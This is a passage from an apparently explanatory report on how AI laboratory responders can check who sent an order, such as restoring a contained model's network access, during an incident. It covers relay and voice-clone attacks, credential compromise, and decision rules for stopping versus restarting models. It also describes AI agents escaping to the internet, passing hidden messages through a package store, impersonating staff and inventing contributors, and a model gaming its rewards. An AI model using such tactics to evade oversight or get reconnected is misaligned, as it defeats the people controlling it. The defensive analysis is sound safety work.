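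The random number prevents replay. An adversary who recorded the whole exchange could play back 518204 the following night, but the engineer's device would have picked a different number, say 70355128, and would expect a different code. The old code would have only a one-in-a-million chance of matching. A digitally signed order can be replayed three weeks later unless it contains something fresh. The number must come from the engineer, because a caller who could suggest one would suggest the old one.

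The director's answer depends on the time, so it stays valid only for a limited period. M'Raihi and colleagues use one-minute steps by default. Two tired people reading numbers to each other may need longer, so the engineer's device could accept answers for the current minute and the two before it, but this would triple the chance of a lucky guess.

Including the name stops an impostor from using the engineer's device to get the director's code. Both devices hold the same key, so without the name, an impostor challenged with 48210937 could send that number to the engineer in chat, as if the director were checking him, and get back the correct code. With the name included, the engineer's device computes his own code, which the impostor can't use to pose as the director. M'Raihi and colleagues designed a version for two parties to check each other, which has a similar effect because each side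 sends its own random number and the order of the numbers depends on who is answering.

### Relay attacks

A fresh number does not protect against an adversary that relays messages between two real people. Suppose the code covers only the random number and the time. The adversary rings the engineer in the director's voice and orders him to restore the model's network access. At the same time, it rings the director in the engineer's voice, says he is about to disconnect a second cluster, and asks to run the check first. The adversary repeats the engineer's number to the director, then repeats her correct code to the engineer. His device shows a match, so he reconnects the model.

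Both colleagues followed the procedure and neither key leaked. The adversary needed only two phone numbers and two cloned voices, so it could do this at level 1. Personal questions, code words, printed tables and authenticator apps fail in the same way. NIST does not consider a code phishing-resistant if a person copies it by hand, because nothing ties the code to the session the person meant to use it for.

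One of Schneier's readers describes a subtler attack, in which an AI system connects two real people on a call, then imitates each of them to the other for a few sentences in the middle. A code they exchanged at the start of the call would be genuine, but it would not authenticate the inserted sentences.

Tying the code to the exact order stops the attack on the engineer. The director has entered "disconnect network access, cluster 9", so her code does not match the one the engineer's device computes for "restore network access, cluster 7". The adversary can now pass on only an order the director has approved.

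Several things can still go wrong. If the order is vague, such as "proceed as agreed", the adversary can attach its own meaning to it. The director may knowingly approve a dangerous order because someone has shown her a forged report. Malware on her device could display one order while computing the code for another. An adversary in the middle can hold back a genuine stop order, or pass on a genuine order with an addition such as "and use the new password I'm about to send you". The code does not cover the addition, so the engineer has to treat it as unverified.

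People can also defeat the check by approving things without reading them. NIST no longer accepts sign-in methods in which a user compares two numbers and taps "approve", because people tap without comparing. Attackers also send so many requests that someone approves one to make them stop. The director should therefore enter the order herself. But "restore cluster 7" and "restore access to cluster 7" produce different codes, so honest colleagues would fail the check if they worded the order differently. Choosing from a short list of standard orders would prevent most of these mismatches.

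M'Raihi and colleagues also suggest including an identifier for the connection, which would expose some attackers in the middle, but an ordinary phone call has no identifier that both people can see. A simpler remedy is for the engineer to call the director's recorded number before running the check. The adversary then can't sit between them unless it controls her number, the phone network or one of the phones.

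### Comparing encryption keys in person

An interceptor can also get in the middle of encrypted calls and messages. When two phones set up a connection, the interceptor can agree on one key with the director's phone and another with the engineer's, then decrypt everything and pass it on. *ZRTP* (Zimmermann, 2011) describes a defence for internet calls. Each phone displays a short string computed from its key, and the two people read their strings to each other. If someone is intercepting the call, the strings should differ.

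A 16-bit string has 65,536 possible values, so an interceptor has a 1 in 65,536 chance of escaping notice on each attempt. Such a short string is enough only because each phone commits to its part of the key exchange before it receives the other's. Without that step, the interceptor could try thousands of keys in private until it found two that gave the same string.

Reading the strings aloud relies on the two people recognising each other's voices. Zimmermann warned that a robot voice is useless for this because an interceptor can easily forge it, and required "a real live human" at the other end. Voice cloning has extended the problem to human voices. An interceptor could imitate the director's voice to read the engineer the string he expects, and imitate the engineer's voice to read the director the string she expects. Conference calls, which response teams use constantly, pose another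 difficulty because each participant has a separate encrypted connection to the server, and so a different string.

It is safer to compare keys in person, before the incident. Messaging apps such as Signal let two users compare a number or scan a code derived from both their keys. After that, a message under the director's name comes from a device with the key that the engineer checked. It may still come from malware on that device, or from a laptop that someone has linked to the account. Software can also have flaws. *Wiretapping End-to-End Encrypted VoIP Calls* (2017) reports one in apps that used Zimmermann's method, which allowed wiretapping even when users compared the strings correctly.

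### The guest list

In March 2025, senior US officials discussed plans to bomb the Houthis in Yemen in a group chat on Signal. Michigan Public's *The inside story of how a journalist was sent White House war plans* (2025) reports that Jeffrey Goldberg, the editor of The Atlantic, received a connection request on 11 March from a user identified as Michael Waltz, the national security adviser. Two days later Goldberg was in the chat. Eighteen people took part, including the vice-president and the defence secretary, and none of the others seemed to notice him.

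The chat contained details of the strikes about two hours before they began on 15 March, according to the DoD Inspector General (2025), the Pentagon's internal watchdog. The National Security Council said the messages appeared to be authentic, Fortune (2025) reported.

None of these accounts describes anyone breaking Signal's encryption, and nobody needed to. Encryption stops people outside a group from reading its messages, but it doesn't protect them from someone a member has added by mistake.

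According to Bloomberg Government's *Atlantic Editor Included in Trump Team's War Plan Text Group* (2025), Goldberg first thought the request was fake and only later concluded that the account really belonged to Waltz. Waltz and the other officials in the chat did not notice that Goldberg, a journalist, was in it.

Comparing keys in person would have exposed him, but a group of 18 has 153 pairs of people who would each need to compare. Checking the membership is much quicker. The incident commander could read the list of participants aloud at the start and after every change, remove anyone nobody can vouch for, and let only one named person add members. An impostor may also have renamed an account to match someone on the list, so the commander should check each account against the number or key on record.

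### Hardware keys and passkeys

Two people who use a printed card or a computed code both hold the same secret. With a digital signature, the director keeps a private key to herself and gives everyone else a public key, which they can use to check her signatures but not to produce them.

A team of twelve responders needs 12 × 11 ÷ 2 = 66 secrets if every pair shares a different one, but only 12 signing keys if each person has their own. A thirteenth member adds 12 more secrets or one more key. Setting up 66 secrets is tedious but feasible. If all twelve meet in one room, six pairs can work at once, so eleven rounds of two minutes take 22 minutes.

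A single secret for the whole team would be easier still, but an adversary that got it from one member's phone could pose as any of the twelve. With a separate secret for each pair, the same phone would let it pose as the phone's owner to the other eleven, and as any of the eleven to the owner. With signing keys, it could pose only as the owner. Signatures are also better evidence of who gave an order. An engineer who shares a secret with the director could have computed her code himself, so a code in the log can't settle a later dispute about whether she gave the order.

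A hardware key is a small device that keeps the private key inside and signs only when its owner presses a button. A passkey is a similar key on a phone or computer. Many passkeys sync between their owner's devices through a cloud account, which makes them easier to replace but gives an adversary another place to steal them from. NIST does not allow synced keys at the highest of its three assurance levels.

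Both kinds of key resist relay attacks on websites. Under WebAuthn, the technical standard they use, the key that answers depends on the web address the browser is actually connected to. A fake sign-in page at another address therefore can't obtain an answer that works on the real page. This protection works even when the user isn't paying attention, which is a great advantage when responders are tired.

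A phone call has no web address, though, so the laboratory would need a small approval site. The director signs in with her key, chooses the order and signs it along with the time and a fresh number. The engineer acts on the signed order and ignores whatever the caller says. The site must not use the company's identity provider for sign-in, or an adversary at level 3 could get in. The engineer's device should also check the director's signature itself, because an adversary that took over the site could otherwise display fake orders.

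Most hardware keys have no screen, so malware on the director's laptop could show her a disconnection order while sending the key a reconnection order to sign. A laptop or tablet that staff use only for approvals reduces that risk. The same applies to any code app or encrypted messenger that has to work at level 4.

### Vouching in person

Suppose the director is in the office with the head of security, who has known her for years. The engineer contacts the head of security by one of the methods above and asks whether the director is there and what she has ordered. This can establish more than any code, because the head of security can see that the director is a person, recognise her and notice whether someone is standing over her.

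If the head of security vouches for the director by phone, the engineer can be no surer of the director's identity than he is of the head of security's. If the caller puts the head of security on the line, that voice provides no more assurance than the lawyer did in the alleged bank frauds. The person who vouches also has to know the director. A contractor who met her that evening and read her badge can confirm only that a woman with a badge is in the room.

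### Who recorded the key?

All of these methods compare what the engineer receives tonight with an earlier record. If the adversary supplied the original number or key, the adversary will keep passing the check. The agents' signed messages in July had the same weakness.

Recording these numbers and keys is called enrolment. For each entry, the team should write down whose it is, who checked that person's identity and how, and the date. NIST requires services to record the date and time whenever they add, renew or replace a device, and recommends noting where the request came from. A response team can do most of its enrolment at an ordinary meeting where people who know each other exchange numbers and keys face to face. If everyone leaves with a dated printout, they will still have the original entries if an adversary later edits the online copy.

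The date a key was recorded matters because an intrusion often begins long before anyone declares an incident. On 20 July, someone at OpenAI might have trusted a key recorded on 10 July because it came before the alarm on 19 July, but agents had first taken over the package store in June. The team should treat entries made after the earliest sign of intrusion as doubtful until someone rechecks them.

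### Replacing a lost device during the incident

Suppose the director leaves her phone in a taxi at 01:00 and rings the engineer from a borrowed one. Her explanation is true, but an impostor would also say "I've lost my phone, this is my new number." NIST's *Authenticator Lifecycle Management*, part of an older edition of the guidelines, identifies this kind of recovery as a common weak point, and Clorox alleges that its intruder got in this way.

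The team should suspend a lost phone's keys immediately. NIST advises treating a lost device as stolen, and judges that leaving a compromised device active is usually worse than cancelling a good one by mistake. Which mistake is worse is less clear in an AI incident, because an adversary might report the incident commander's phone as lost to silence her. A named deputy should be ready to take over while the team investigates the report.

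The director can prove who she is much more easily if she has a backup. NIST recommends that people have at least two means of authentication, and describes recovery codes that they keep offline, for example on paper. Each code has at least 64 random bits, or about 20 decimal digits, and works once. The director could keep one in a sealed envelope at home, but she couldn't get to it from an airport.

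If she has no backup, two enrolled colleagues who know her could meet her in person, record a new key and each confirm it to the team from their own devices. NIST has a milder version, in which people name trusted associates who can receive recovery codes for them. The meeting may have to wait until morning, and the deputy should give the orders until then. If the team skips the check for a well-known director, anyone who can sound like her can get past it too.

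NIST also requires services to notify the account holder of a new device through a channel independent of the one used to add it. For the response team, this could mean messaging the director's old phone and calling her home. If she still has the old phone, she can see from the message that someone is impersonating her.

### Duress signals

A duress signal tells the engineer that someone is forcing the director to give an order, without alerting the person who is forcing her. It could be an innocent-sounding phrase, or a second PIN for her code device that produces normal-looking codes which only the engineer's device can detect as a warning. An AI system could coerce the director by threatening to publish her private messages, and a human accomplice could threaten her with violence.

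One of Schneier's readers suggests reserving the ordinary code word as a distress signal for when an adversary can see and hear the person using it. This is a good idea because the word stays secret until someone needs it.

Duress signals have serious weaknesses. A coercer who knows the team uses one can demand both the normal PIN and the duress PIN, and threaten consequences if help arrives. People hardly ever use the signal, so they may forget it under stress or give it by accident. Suppose that in 10,000 checks, one involves real coercion and tired colleagues enter the duress PIN by mistake in 20. Even if the coerced person remembers the signal, only one warning in 21 is real, and a team that has seen several false ones may stop reacting.

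An adversary that finds the duress phrase in the written response plan can also use it. It could call the engineer in the director's voice and say the phrase just before she gives a genuine order to disconnect the model, so that he might disregard her. The phrase should therefore be kept on paper or in people's memories, and hearing it should not automatically cancel a stop order.

The engineer also has to know what to do when he receives one. Refusing a reconnection order outright may put the director in danger. He could instead say that the system is slow and the order is in progress while he contacts the incident commander by another route. Someone has to write that script beforehand, since few people could improvise it convincingly.

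### Comparing the methods

The table shows what each method proves when the check succeeds, and how well it withstands an adversary at each level of access. "Relay" means the adversary can pass the check by forwarding a real person's answers. "At risk" means the result depends on what the adversary has found or how the team has set up the method. The level 4 ratings assume the code, app or key is on, or connected to, a device the adversary controls, and would be better with a clean spare device.

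These ratings follow from how the methods work, not from trials with response teams. None of the methods shows that the director has the authority to give the order, so the engineer still has to look that up in the response plan.

| Method | Is it a person? | Is it the director? | Is she acting freely, on her own devices? | May she order this? | Is the order current and unaltered? | Level 1: public information | Level 2: stolen chat tokens | Level 3: identity provider | Level 4: responders' devices |
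|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call-back to a recorded number | Partly | Partly | No | No | Yes | Holds, barring a SIM swap | Same | Same | Fails |
| Personal question | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | Relay | At risk | At risk | At risk |
| Fixed code word | Partly | No, any member knows it | No | No | No | Relay | At risk | At risk | Fails |
| Printed one-time codes | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | Relay | Relay | Relay | Relay |
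| Computed code over the random number and time only | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | Relay | Relay | Relay | Fails |
| Computed code that includes the order | Partly | Partly | No | No | Yes | Holds | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| Messaging keys compared in person | No | Partly | No | No | Yes | Holds | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| Order signed with a hardware key | Partly | Partly | No | No | Yes | Holds | Holds | Holds, if run separately | At risk |
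| Vouching by a colleague in the room | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Depends on the check of the colleague | Same | Same | Same |

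## Would personhood credentials help?

A personhood credential is a digital credential that shows its holder is a real person without revealing who they are. It would do little to help the engineer at 02:00, who needs to know whether the caller is the director. It could be more useful when a laboratory deals with strangers, such as members of the public who report that its model has harmed them.

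*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) makes the case for such credentials. The paper has 32 authors from OpenAI, Microsoft, several universities and other organisations. Its concern is scale, because one person with cheap AI tools can run many convincing fake accounts. It does not endorse any particular system.

### How the credential works

An issuer, such as a government or a company, checks that an applicant is a person and has not already received a credential from it. It can do this with an identity document, a biometric such as an iris scan, or the word of people who have already enrolled. The applicant can then show the credential to a service, such as a social network, without enrolling again. Adler and colleagues thought AI systems could not pass for a person offline or break modern cryptography, and the scheme relies on both limits.

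Personhood credentials must meet two requirements. First, each issuer gives a person at most one credential, which either expires or needs regular proof that the original holder still has it. Second, the holder uses a different pseudonym with each service, and the services cannot link these pseudonyms even if they pool their records with the issuer.

The privacy comes from a zero-knowledge proof, which lets someone prove a statement without revealing anything except that it is true. A common illustration uses a ring-shaped corridor with a locked door at the far side. Alice says she has the key. She walks in by the left or right branch while Bob isn't looking, and Bob then calls out which branch she must come back by. She can always do this if she has the key. Otherwise she succeeds only if she happened to choose that branch, so her chance of passing 20 rounds is about one in a million. If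 she passes them all, Bob is convinced that she has the key, even though she never showed it to him.

Suppose a laboratory opens a web form for people who think its escaped model has contacted them, and a woman who maintains an open-source project wants to report a suspicious contributor. The steps below follow Adler and colleagues' sketch and add a fresh random number to prevent replay.

1. Months earlier, her phone created a private key and a matching public key. The issuer checked her passport and added the public key to its list of valid credentials. The private key stayed on her phone.
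2. The form sends her phone a fresh random number.
3. Her phone computes her pseudonym for this form: pseudonym = Hash(private key, name of the form).
4. Her phone produces a proof that it holds a private key matching some public key on the list, and that it used the same private key to compute the pseudonym. The proof includes the random number.
5. The form checks the proof. The laboratory learns that someone on the list sent the report, but not who. If she sends another report under a different name, the same pseudonym appears.

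Another service would see a different pseudonym, because the hash includes the service's name. The hash must also include her private key. If her phone used the public key instead, the issuer could identify her by hashing every public key on its list and checking which result matches her pseudonym.

Each issuer gives a person only one credential, but if the form accepts three issuers, one person could report under three pseudonyms. Adler and colleagues accept this because three fake accounts do much less damage than a hundred.

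### Why the engineer needs more

Adler and colleagues acknowledge that a personhood credential does not by default confirm its holder's legal identity, so it cannot show whether the holder is using their own likeness or someone else's. The deputy who cloned the director's voice would pass a personhood check with his own credential, and the human intruders who join companies' response calls could pass too.

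A pseudonym could identify the director if the team had recorded it when they met her in person. The engineer could then check that the same holder was contacting them. But an enrolled staff key would do the same job, and the team can set one up without an outside issuer. The key can also sign the order itself.

The credential does not show that a person chose the words, either. Its holder can lend it, have it stolen or read out text a model wrote. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear if services don't limit its use. People there would pass the check and hand the account to an AI system, much as bot operators now pay people a fraction of a cent to solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep bots out.

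They also suggest that an AI assistant could use its owner's credential to show that it acts for a real person. The director's software assistant could then have attached a valid proof to the order to restore access that it sent overnight, even though no person had made that decision.

They argue that the per-person limit contains the damage when someone lends a credential. Someone who hands a verified dating account to an AI system can run one deceptive profile instead of hundreds. That is a good answer for a dating site, but a single false order may be enough to reconnect a dangerous model. The limit would have been more useful against AISI's agent, which invented several contributors to put pressure on one maintainer. If the project had required a credential for each contributor, the agent would have had to steal or borrow several.

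### Where a credential would help

These credentials would help most when a laboratory must take reports from strangers. Suppose 40 people send genuine reports of harm and an agent sends 2,000 false ones to bury them. At five minutes each, staff would need 170 hours to read them all. Suppose also that 30 of the 40 people have credentials, the agent has stolen five, and the laboratory reads one report per credential first. Staff could read those 35 reports in about three hours.

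The other ten genuine reports are mixed in with the 1,995 false ones, so the laboratory should use credentials to decide which reports to read first, not which to reject. These figures are invented, and an agent with more stolen credentials would do better.

A credential could also help colleagues or callers who have lost their speech and talk through a clone of their own voice, by showing that a person is behind it.

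Checking newly hired contractors is another reasonable use. The credential would make it harder for an AI system to invent an engineer from the cloud provider, and if one holder tried to join as two contractors, the laboratory would see the same pseudonym twice. But the credential would not show that the cloud provider had sent the contractor, so someone would still have to call the provider on a number recorded beforehand.

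Responders from two organisations may also need to meet before they share a staff directory. Requiring a personhood credential from an outside issuer could keep out an AI system that lacks one, but participants would still have to verify each other's names and roles.

### Personhood checks in video meetings

The largest scheme that Adler and colleagues mention is World ID, formerly Worldcoin, which had announced 6 million sign-ups by July 2024. Its issuer uses a device called an Orb to photograph a person's face and irises. By then, British Columbia's government was also issuing a similar credential. Proof of Humanity, which relies on people vouching for each other, had only about 17,000 members in 2022.

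World ID has since moved into workplace meetings. In April, Zoom (2026) announced a partnership with World ID's developer, Tools for Humanity. Torpey (2026) reports that the product became available to Zoom's business customers on 18 October. The software compares the Orb's picture of the user, a new selfie and a frame from the meeting video. If all three match, a badge appears on the user's video tile.

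Matching the video to a picture taken at enrolment is stronger than a bare personhood credential because it ties the credential to the face on the screen. A fraudster using software to look like the director should fail, since the video would not match the picture of his own face. If the director's face matches and the engineer knows her well, he has fairly good evidence that she is on the call. The fake colleagues at Arup would presumably have had no badges, but the employee would have found that odd only if his real colleagues normally had them.

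One check keeps the badge on a Zoom account for 24 hours by default, and an employer can extend this to 30 days, according to Torpey. Someone who took over the account in that period might appear with the badge. Zoom describes an option to ask any participant for a new check during a call, which a response team would be wise to use before acting on an important order. These checks don't help with ordinary phone calls.

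Outside Zoom, "verified human" can mean much less. According to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026), World ID offers checks by selfie, official identity document or iris scan, and each company chooses which to require. Adler and colleagues recommend that standards bodies reconsider how much they trust selfies. World's chief product officer, Tiago Sada, fairly described World ID's limits when he told Axios that it works more like a replacement for CAPTCHAs than a traditional identity system.

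The early customers are not strong evidence that the product works. Torpey notes that some of the first financial firms to try it, or their cryptocurrency arms, had also bought World's digital currency, and that World had named no bank as a customer. Axios reports that DocuSign was testing World ID to confirm that a person is behind a digital signature. That check alone would not have stopped the alleged lawyer scheme, because humans were running it. Okta and Vercel were working on tools to verify that a person had approved certain actions, which is closer to what the director's assistant needed. World has also introduced a way to reserve concert tickets for verified humans, and the limit of one credential per person suits that use well.

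Ide and Sharma (2025), in *Personhood Credentials*, interviewed 23 people, who were wary of the credentials partly because the technology was new and its risks unknown. Their preferences depended on what data they would have to give, who issued the credential and what they would use it for. Participants suggested expiry dates and periodic biometric checks to stop anyone except the intended holder from using a credential. Because these are opinions about design, we can't tell from them how often the checks would stop an impostor.

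### Credentials that name their holder

Responders usually need a credential that names its holder. In a staff certificate, the laboratory signs a statement that a particular key belongs to a particular employee. The engineer can use it to check a colleague he has never met, and it can include the colleague's job. But because the laboratory issues the certificates, an adversary who controls the issuing system could certify an employee who does not exist.

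Beyond Identity's *RealityCheck* brings this approach to Zoom. It signs users in with a phishing-resistant method, then shows each participant's authentication status on their video, with more detail in a side panel. An authenticated status is more useful to the engineer than proof that the participant is human, though someone using the director's unlocked laptop might still appear authenticated. It would also be wise to check whether the product depends on the company's identity provider.

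Government credentials can name people too. Estonia's national identity card lets citizens sign contracts online and shows which cardholder signed. The European Union's digital identity wallets are meant to let people disclose only what a service needs, so they could support either kind of check. But a legal name does not show that someone works at the laboratory, let alone that she is currently in command.

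The advantage of a government credential is that its issuer is outside the laboratory. Suppose the director has lost her phone at an airport, and the only person who can meet her is a contractor who doesn't know her. Many passports have a chip containing the holder's name and photograph, signed by the issuing state. The contractor could read the chip and compare the photograph with her face, which is much better than reading her badge. Many identity cards in the US lack this chip, and remote checks of them often rely on a photo or video that an adversary could fake.

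| Credential | Is it a person? | Which person? | Employer or role? | Main weakness in an incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personhood credential | A person enrolled, but may have lent it | No | No | One borrowed credential is enough |
| World ID badge in Zoom | Yes, when the check runs | Only if the viewer knows the face | No | The badge can outlast the check |
| Staff certificate | Partly | Yes | Yes | An adversary may control the laboratory's issuing system |
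| Government digital identity | A person enrolled, but may have lent it | Yes, by legal name | No | It does not show who may give orders |

### Objections and replies

The privacy objection has had the most practical effect. Adler and colleagues reply that services cannot trace or link a holder's activity and that issuers should store as little as possible. But a zero-knowledge proof protects people when they use a credential, while regulators have mostly objected to how World enrols them. Torpey reports that Hong Kong's privacy commissioner called the collection of face and iris images "unnecessary and excessive" in 2024. In 2025, Kenya's High Court ordered the deletion of biometric data and the Philippines' privacy regulator told the company to stop. Both found that payments in digital currency had undermined people's consent. The Next Web's *Zoom partners with Sam Altman’s World* (2026)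 mentions continuing action in Spain and Germany.

World says users keep their own images on their phones, and Sada points to its open-source code. Adler and colleagues note that a personhood credential need not use biometrics. Neither reply settles whether employees can freely consent. World offers to install Orbs in employers' offices, and an employee may find it hard to refuse a scan her boss has asked for.

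Stronger privacy also makes theft harder to deal with. If an issuer keeps no record of who holds which credential, it can't tell which one to cancel when someone loses a phone. Adler and colleagues suggest backup codes and short expiry periods, but a stolen credential that expires next week would still work throughout the first night of an incident. Making the expiry period very short would lock out more genuine people.

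Credentials can also exclude people. Adler and colleagues cite an estimate that 850 million people have no official identity document, and they worry about refugees and about older people who struggle with the technology. They recommend alternative ways to enrol and would prefer services to make credentials optional. They also argue that credentials could help some of the 3.3 billion people who have no official digital identity for online transactions.

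A single issuer could refuse credentials to its critics or create false ones for its own use. Adler and colleagues therefore want several issuers, outside audits and perhaps a governing body with many kinds of members. More issuers give people more choice but let each person hold more credentials, and Adler and colleagues leave that trade-off to further research.

Relying on World would pose a particular problem for OpenAI, because its chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded World. Any laboratory would also face the risk that its adversary could compromise the issuer. Adler and colleagues write that AI systems cannot forge these credentials, but an agent with administrator access to the issuer's list could add its own public keys without breaking any cryptography. Every service using the credentials would then accept those keys as belonging to real people, and the pseudonyms would make it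 hard to tell which accounts were false.

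## When should an instruction be obeyed if its sender cannot be confirmed?

Suppose the engineer hangs up on the 02:00 caller and rings the director's number on file, but nobody answers. He can neither confirm the order to restore network access nor show that it is false. His next step should depend partly on how likely the order is to be false, but mostly on how much harm would come from obeying a false order or refusing a real one.

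### Comparing the costs

Let p be the chance that the order is false, D the cost of not carrying out a genuine order, and F the cost of carrying out a false one. If the engineer obeys, his expected cost is pF. If he refuses, it is (1 − p)D. Obeying is cheaper when pF < (1 − p)D, which rearranges to:

p < D / (D + F)

Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so they can be in any unit. The values below are illustrative.

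| Order | D | F | Obey if the chance that it is false is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause this run | 100 | 1 | 99% |
| Wipe the machines this run is using | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Switch off the monitoring | 10 | 500 | 2% |
| Restore network access | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |

Nobody can estimate p precisely at two in the morning, but the thresholds are so extreme that a rough estimate is enough. To refuse the pause, the engineer would have to be at least 99% sure that the order was fake, and an odd tone of voice can't make him that sure. Obeying the restoration order would require the chance of a fake to be below 1%, which a familiar voice can't establish.

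He would need quite a lot of evidence to restore access. He should obey only if the odds that the order is false are below D to F, or 1 to 100. Suppose the odds start at 1 to 4. If a colleague of his own choosing is as reliable as the one in the fake-lawyer example, her confirmation lowers the odds to 1 to 76, which is not quite enough. If a second, equally reliable colleague checks independently and also confirms the order, the odds fall to 1 to 1,444.

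The caller may try to change the engineer's estimate of the harms instead of the odds. In the 02:00 call, the caller tells the engineer that the shutdown is ruining an important evaluation. If the engineer believes this and raises D from 10 to 500, the threshold rises from 1% to 33%. A laboratory should therefore roughly estimate the harms for common orders in advance, so that the engineer doesn't have to rely on the caller's estimates.

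He can also reduce F by doing only part of what the caller asks. Reconnecting one machine to one internal address while a colleague watches might cut F from 1,000 to 50, which would raise the threshold to 17%. But if F could be a million, he should refuse unless the chance that the order is false is below about 1 in 100,000. A phone call is unlikely to provide that much assurance, so staff should give such orders only in person.

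### Stopping first and checking afterwards

The engineer should therefore need little proof to stop a model but a lot to restart it. Waiting while he checks does serious harm if a stop order is genuine, but usually does little if a restart order is. If he is told to stop the run, he should pause it at once and then look for the director, but he should find her before restarting it.

Some industries allow any employee to stop work that looks unsafe. A laboratory with the same policy would have little need to authenticate stop orders, because the engineer could treat the call as a tip-off and pause the run on his own authority, whoever the caller was. A restart order would still need to be authenticated, because the laboratory has good reason to limit who may give one.

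The July incident suggests that a restart also needs proof about the system itself. OpenAI resumed its tests on 7 July, and agents got back onto the public internet the next day. OpenAI reports that the leaders responsible for detection and response had not known that agents were using the package store to leave each other messages. As far as anyone has reported, the decision to resume was genuine, so checking the identity of whoever gave the order would not have helped.

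### When a stop order does harm

An engineer who cannot confirm who sent an order should judge it by the harm that obeying it would do if it were fake. Even an order to stop something can be dangerous. Switching off the monitoring would keep the defenders from seeing what is happening, and shutting down the isolated model that is analysing the logs would slow them down. Wiping a machine destroys evidence that pausing it would keep. Stopping a model that runs a public service could harm people who depend on it.

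A false pause can also waste expensive work, though laboratories have accepted much larger losses than an hour's delay. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company threw away three days of training on its Mythos Preview model in February after finding signs that the model was gaming its rewards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some of its training after the July incident, and reports that its new security standards brought "great cost and delays" to research. Both companies knew the facts and chose to accept these losses, so the examples show only that such losses are bearable, and a company might feel differently about losing three days to a hoax.

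The harm from a false pause also includes the delay in undoing it. Restarting the run requires strong proof, so a run paused at 02:00 may well stay paused until the morning. A laboratory could allow a quicker restart when investigators have established that the stop order was a hoax and found no other sign of trouble. But this would give an adversary a reason to persuade investigators that a genuine stop order was a hoax.

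False stop orders can also teach staff to ignore real ones. Suppose each false pause makes staff 2 percentage points more likely to ignore the next genuine stop order, and ignoring a genuine order does 100 units of harm. F, the expected harm from obeying a false order, then rises from 1 to 3, and the engineer should obey unless he is at least 97% sure the order is false, down from 99%. Even if the effect were five times as large, the threshold would still be about 90%. The argument for obeying a single unconfirmed pause is therefore fairly robust. If twenty arrive in one night, the incident commander should treat them as an attack on the team and have someone trace the source.

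Sensible limits can keep F low. An unconfirmed order could be allowed to pause one run or one cluster, but not to delete anything or affect monitoring, logs or the response team's own channels. The pause should save the run's state so that work can resume from the same point, and automatically alert a named reviewer. It should not expire if the reviewer doesn't confirm it within an hour, because an adversary could then get the model running again by keeping the reviewer busy.

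### Requiring several approvals

A two-person rule requires two authorised people to approve an action independently. A more general version requires approval from any k of n people, so the team doesn't depend on two particular people being awake at night.

Suppose a laboratory names five people who can approve a restart. An impostor fools each of them independently 5% of the time, and each is reachable at night 60% of the time. With two approvals required, a false order succeeds if the impostor fools at least two people. The chance of this is one minus the chances of fooling nobody and of fooling exactly one:

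1 − 0.95⁵ − 5 × 0.05 × 0.95⁴ = 2.3%

Replacing 0.05 with 0.6 and 0.95 with 0.4 in the same formula gives a 91% chance that at least two approvers are reachable.

| Approvals required, out of five | False order approved | Enough approvers reachable at night |
|---|---|---|
| One | 22.6% | 99% |
| Two | 2.3% | 91% |
| Three | 0.12% | 68% |

The middle column assumes that the impostor reaches all five approvers. Accepting approval from any one of them is worse than relying on a single named approver, who would be fooled only 5% of the time, because the impostor can try each of the five until one believes it. For a stop order, though, accepting any one approval is a good rule, since somebody will almost always answer.

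The laboratory can choose between two and three approvals by comparing their expected losses. Suppose one restart order in five is false, obeying a false order causes a loss of 1,000, and delaying a genuine one until morning causes a loss of 10. The expected loss per order is then about 5.2 with two approvals and 2.8 with three, so the third approver is worth having.

That result holds only if the approvers make mistakes independently. If all five join the same call and hear the same cloned voice, or read the same forged report, they may all be fooled. In the worst case, the impostor fools either all of them or none, so a false order succeeds 5% of the time however many approvals the laboratory requires.

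In a milder and more realistic case, one fake in 50 is good enough to convince all five approvers, and each approver is still fooled 5% of the time overall. A false order then succeeds 2.9% of the time if two approvals are required and 2.0% if three are. The expected loss is about 6.4 with two and 6.6 with three, so requiring a third approval is no longer worth the extra delay.

Approvers are more independent if they check different things. One could call the director using the number on file, another could ask the data centre what the model is doing, and a third could check the written criteria for recovery. None of them should see the others' answers before giving their own. Even this might not have prevented the restart on 7 July, because five OpenAI leaders checking separately would not have known to ask about the agents' messages.

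The laboratory also has to enforce the rule. If a server counts the approvals, an adversary with administrator access to it may be able to skip the count. The laboratory could instead encrypt the paused model's files and split the key, using a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. For two approvals out of five, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each person holds a different point elsewhere on that line. Any two points determine the line and therefore the key, but one point reveals nothing about the key, because a line through it could cross the axis at any height. For three approvals, a parabola replaces the line. Somebody still has to combine the points on a machine that the adversary doesn't control.

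### How the US military authenticates nuclear orders

The United States has long combined several of these methods in its procedure for launching nuclear missiles. The president proves his identity by challenge and response. An officer reads out a short code, and the president answers from a card he carries. A coded message then goes to the launch crews, who compare part of it with codes from a locked safe. Each underground launch centre has two officers, who must both find the message valid and turn their keys at the same time.

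Land-based missiles also need launch commands from two of the five crews in a squadron. The squadron can still launch if an attack destroys three of its launch centres or if three crews refuse.

These checks establish that the president gave the order, but not that the order is a good one. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training to be a launch officer, asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the training and later discharged him. Nobody else has to approve the president's decision, so the two-person rule applies only to carrying it out. A laboratory about to restart a dangerous model should also have a second person judge whether the decision is right.

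A launch order also differs in that both D and F are enormous, because the military wants the missiles to launch on every genuine order and never on a false one. If the two harms were equal, the rule above would allow a launch whenever the order was more likely than not to be genuine, which would be absurd. The rule only picks the less harmful of two mistakes, and here both are intolerable, so the military has to make authentication extremely reliable. A laboratory can avoid much of this difficulty because its orders to stop and to restart are separate, and when in doubt it can usually obey an order to stop and refuse an order to restart.

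Launch crews also have advantages that responders lack. They are on watch in a guarded room, hold codes prepared in advance, and expect only a few kinds of order. Responders are often asleep when the call comes, may include contractors who joined that morning, and must handle orders nobody foresaw. The adversary may also be running on the laboratory's own computers.

### What AI companies have published

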